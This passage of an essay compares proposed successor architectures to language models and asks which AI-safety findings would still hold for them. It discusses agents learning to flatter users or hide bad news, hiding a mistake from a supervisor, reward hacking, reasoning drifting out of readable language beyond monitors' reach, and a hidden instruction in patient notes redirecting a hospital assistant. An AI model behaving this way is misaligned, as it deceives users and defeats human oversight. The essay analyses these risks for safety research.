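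Silver and Sutton acknowledge that such agents could be harder to interpret and would give people fewer chances to intervene. They also see advantages, since an agent could notice that its behaviour worried people and change it, and users could correct a badly chosen reward over time. For example, a fitness agent could learn from a user's complaints to give sleep more weight than steps. But this makes the user's satisfaction part of what the agent optimises. That incentive is similar to the one today's chatbots have, and the agent might learn to please the user or hide bad news.

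According to the news aggregator PulseAugur, Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, has raised $1.1 billion to build a "superlearner" that acquires knowledge and skills without human data. This aim is more radical than the essay's, which allows a system to start with human data, as AlphaProof did. The best evidence that learning from scratch can work still comes from games such as Go and chess.

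### Brain-like AGI

Byrnes's strongest argument is that the algorithm he has in mind already exists in people. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he describes the human cortex as a fairly uniform learning algorithm with about 100 million repeating units. The instructions for building the whole brain fit in our genome, and people invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design. They can also learn to use an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot in a few hours. Byrnes infers that a fairly simple method for general intelligence exists and that language models lack it.

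In *Foom & Doom 2*, he classifies the future system as actor-critic, model-based reinforcement learning. The system learns a model of the world, an actor chooses actions, and a critic estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. A standard version of the critic's learning signal is

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $V(s)$ the critic's estimate before the action and $V(s')$ its estimate afterwards. Suppose the estimate was 0.5, the action earned nothing, the new estimate is 0.8 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Then $\delta$ is 0.22. The critic raises its estimate for the earlier situation, and the actor becomes more likely to repeat the action. Hiding a mistake from a supervisor could produce the same 0.22 as fixing it.

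Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to have more in common with DeepMind's MuZero than with a language model in terms of safety, because MuZero also learns a model and plans with it to earn reward. He doesn't mean a simulated brain or a network of spiking neurons. The system's desires would come from a reward function that people write in code, and he doesn't assume that it would have human drives. He expects such systems to follow that code literally, in ways its programmers didn't intend.

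LeCun's design has much the same parts, with a cost in place of a reward. Byrnes says he and LeCun share many assumptions about what such a machine would look like. They mainly disagree about how hard it is to write the part that determines the machine's goals.

The brain shows that some algorithm can do what people do, but not that researchers will find it soon or that it will run efficiently on digital chips. Byrnes roughly guesses 5 to 25 years. He also guesses that only 0 to 30 person-years of research would separate the first impressive prototype from superintelligence. If he is right, researchers might have almost no time to re-measure the findings judged "to be re-measured."

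### The proposals compared

| Dimension | LeCun's design | Era of experience | Brain-like AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Separate modules for perception, prediction, cost and action | Not specified | World model, actor and critic, with unknown details |
| Training objective | Predict representations, then minimise cost | Reward over a long stream | Reward, with prediction to learn the world model |
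| Data source | Video and other sensors, with some of the system's own actions | Mostly the agent's own actions, with or without a start from human data | The system's own experience, with no imitation of text |
| Learning algorithm | Backpropagation | Reinforcement learning, probably with backpropagation | Undiscovered |
| Hardware substrate | Unchanged | Unchanged | Ordinary digital chips, possibly one gaming GPU |
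| Combination of components | A planner that searches at the time of use | An agent with sensors and tools that keeps learning | One agent that keeps learning |

The verdicts below apply to each proposal as its authors describe it.

| Finding | LeCun's design | Era of experience | Brain-like AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws | To be re-measured: the error is in representations that differ between models | To be re-measured: the agent's own actions determine its data | Constants undercut, smoothness to be re-measured: the algorithm is new |
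| Readable internal features | To be re-measured: the data and objective both change | Intact for familiar concepts after a start from text, otherwise to be re-measured | To be re-measured: nobody knows how it would store concepts |
| Readable chain of thought | Undercut: plans are vectors | To be re-measured after a start from text, otherwise undercut: rewards needn't favour human language | Undercut: nothing forces its reasoning into text |
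| Helpful, human-like character | Undercut: conduct depends on the cost | To be re-measured after a start from text, otherwise undercut: later rewards could change it | Undercut: it doesn't imitate people |
| Reward hacking | To be re-measured: the planner can exploit errors in the cost or the world model | Tendency intact, frequency to be re-measured: measured results are imperfect goals | Tendency intact, frequency to be re-measured: people still have to write the reward |
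| Adversarial examples | Intact: perception is still a network trained by backpropagation | Intact: networks trained by self-play have them too | To be re-measured: the learning algorithm is unknown |
| Tests before release predict use | Intact if learning stops at release, undercut if the main weights keep changing | Undercut: the agent keeps learning | Undercut: the system keeps learning |

### Following the chain of thought

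LeCun's planner doesn't write out its reasoning, but researchers would know where to find its plan, which is an advantage over a chatbot that reasons in vectors. The planner keeps its chosen actions and the states it predicts they will lead to separate from the rest of the computation. The systems in *H-JEPA* plan without a decoder, but researchers could train one to turn each predicted state into a picture or a caption. The decoder might mislead people about states unlike those it was trained on.

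How much a decoder revealed would also depend on how the system planned. Searching for a plan from scratch is slow, so *WARP-JEPA* trains a network to propose plans and uses the world model to compare them. A decoder could reveal the predicted outcome of each plan, but not why the network proposed it. Balestriero's system can also output actions directly without planning, which would leave no plan to decode. LeCun's proposal allows all of these approaches.

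The verdict on Silver and Sutton's proposal depends on whether the agent starts as a chatbot or with random weights. An agent with random weights would not start out with any English. If the agent began as a chatbot, its written English could gradually turn into a private shorthand, as GPT-6 Astra's notes partly did, so people would have to keep checking that its writing was readable for as long as the agent runs.

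Byrnes's proposal leaves the least room for written reasoning. A brain-like system that had learned to talk might sometimes think in words, as people do, but it could also think without them, so monitoring its words would not show how much of its thinking they left out.

### Following helpful character

In LeCun's design, a helpful character would have to come from the cost module, unless the system also learned how to act from people. Balestriero trained *LeWAM* to predict future states and to generate actions like those in its training data. If those actions came from human demonstrations, the training would be a form of imitation, and the system might pick up some of the demonstrators' care. A robot might hand someone a knife handle first because the people it learned from did so. LeCun's 2022 proposal doesn't specify where the actor's candidate actions come from, so the verdict "undercut"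 applies only to a version without imitation.

An agent in the era of experience could inherit a chatbot's character, and researchers would need to know how long it lasted. Ineffable's superlearner wouldn't have a character to inherit, so its developers would face the same unsolved problem as Byrnes: writing a reward that makes the system value kindness for its own sake. If they succeeded, the system might be more reliably kind than a chatbot, but today's chatbots wouldn't be evidence for that.

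### When changes interact

The tables treat each finding as if the changes simply added up. Sometimes two changes that are harmless alone undercut a finding together. Suppose a network trained on human demonstrations proposes plans for a robot, and 5% of its plans are harmful. A robot that carries out one proposal does harm 5% of the time. If the network proposes 32 plans and a sound but imperfect cost picks among them without regard to harm, the figure stays at 5%. It also stays at 5% if the cost wrongly ranks harmful plans best but there is only one plan to rank. With 32 plans and the flawed cost together, the robot does harm whenever at least one of the plans is harmful:

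$$1 - 0.95^{32} \approx 0.81$$

Experiments on the number of plans and on the cost would both have found no effect. This matters for LeCun's design because *WARP-JEPA* chooses the best of 32 candidates.

LeCun's fixed cost could also conflict with continued learning, because the cost module reads the state that perception produces. In a robot, for example, the seventeenth number in that state might be high when a person is close, and the cost would rise with it. If perception keeps learning, it may start to store that information in a different number. The cost module would still read the seventeenth, and the robot could stop keeping its distance although nobody had changed its goals. Engineers could avoid this by freezing perception, but the robot would then learn less. They could instead refit the cost after each update, but it would no longer be fixed.

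Readable reasoning could disappear in the same way. Heavy reward training might weaken a transformer's habit of writing in ordinary language, but the transformer would still leave some written trace. An older kind of recurrent network doesn't need to write, but might still do so out of habit. If such a network also went through heavy reward training, it would have little reason to write anything people could follow.

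Testing every combination of six changes takes 64 training runs, including one with no changes. Testing only that unchanged run, each change alone, and each pair takes 22. The smaller set would detect all three of these interactions but could miss one that appears only when three changes are combined.

### Judging by the label

A new name or a reassuring adjective doesn't show which parts of a system have changed. Alexandre LeBrun, AMI's chief executive, has predicted that "world models" will be the next buzzword and that within six months "every company will call itself a world model to raise funding", according to Financial Express. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes complains that researchers who want to replace language models often describe their work as "controllable", "robust" or "interpretable". He thinks most of them are sincere but mistaken.

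A product with a new name may well contain a language model. *Absolute Zero* started from one despite its title, and the planner in *WARP-JEPA* uses a transformer to generate high-level actions. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander gives a commercial reason to expect such mixtures. He thinks companies won't risk a new approach while language models keep improving, and will try existing proposals once progress stalls. By then they would have very capable language models to build on.

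Suppose a hospital buys an assistant that its maker calls a world model. A planner chooses the assistant's actions, but a language model turns a nurse's request into the objective that the planner optimises. The verdicts in the LeCun column would apply to the planner, while findings about chatbots would still apply to the language model. If someone hid an instruction in a patient's notes and the language model followed it, the planner could competently pursue the wrong goal.

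The language model's role could also vary. If it proposed the plans, its human-like character would influence which actions the planner considered. If it only described finished plans to the nurse, its descriptions could be friendly and readable without reliably explaining how the planner chose them. A buyer who knew only that the product was a world model couldn't tell these systems apart, and would need to ask its maker which component sets the goals, which proposes the actions and which makes the final choice.
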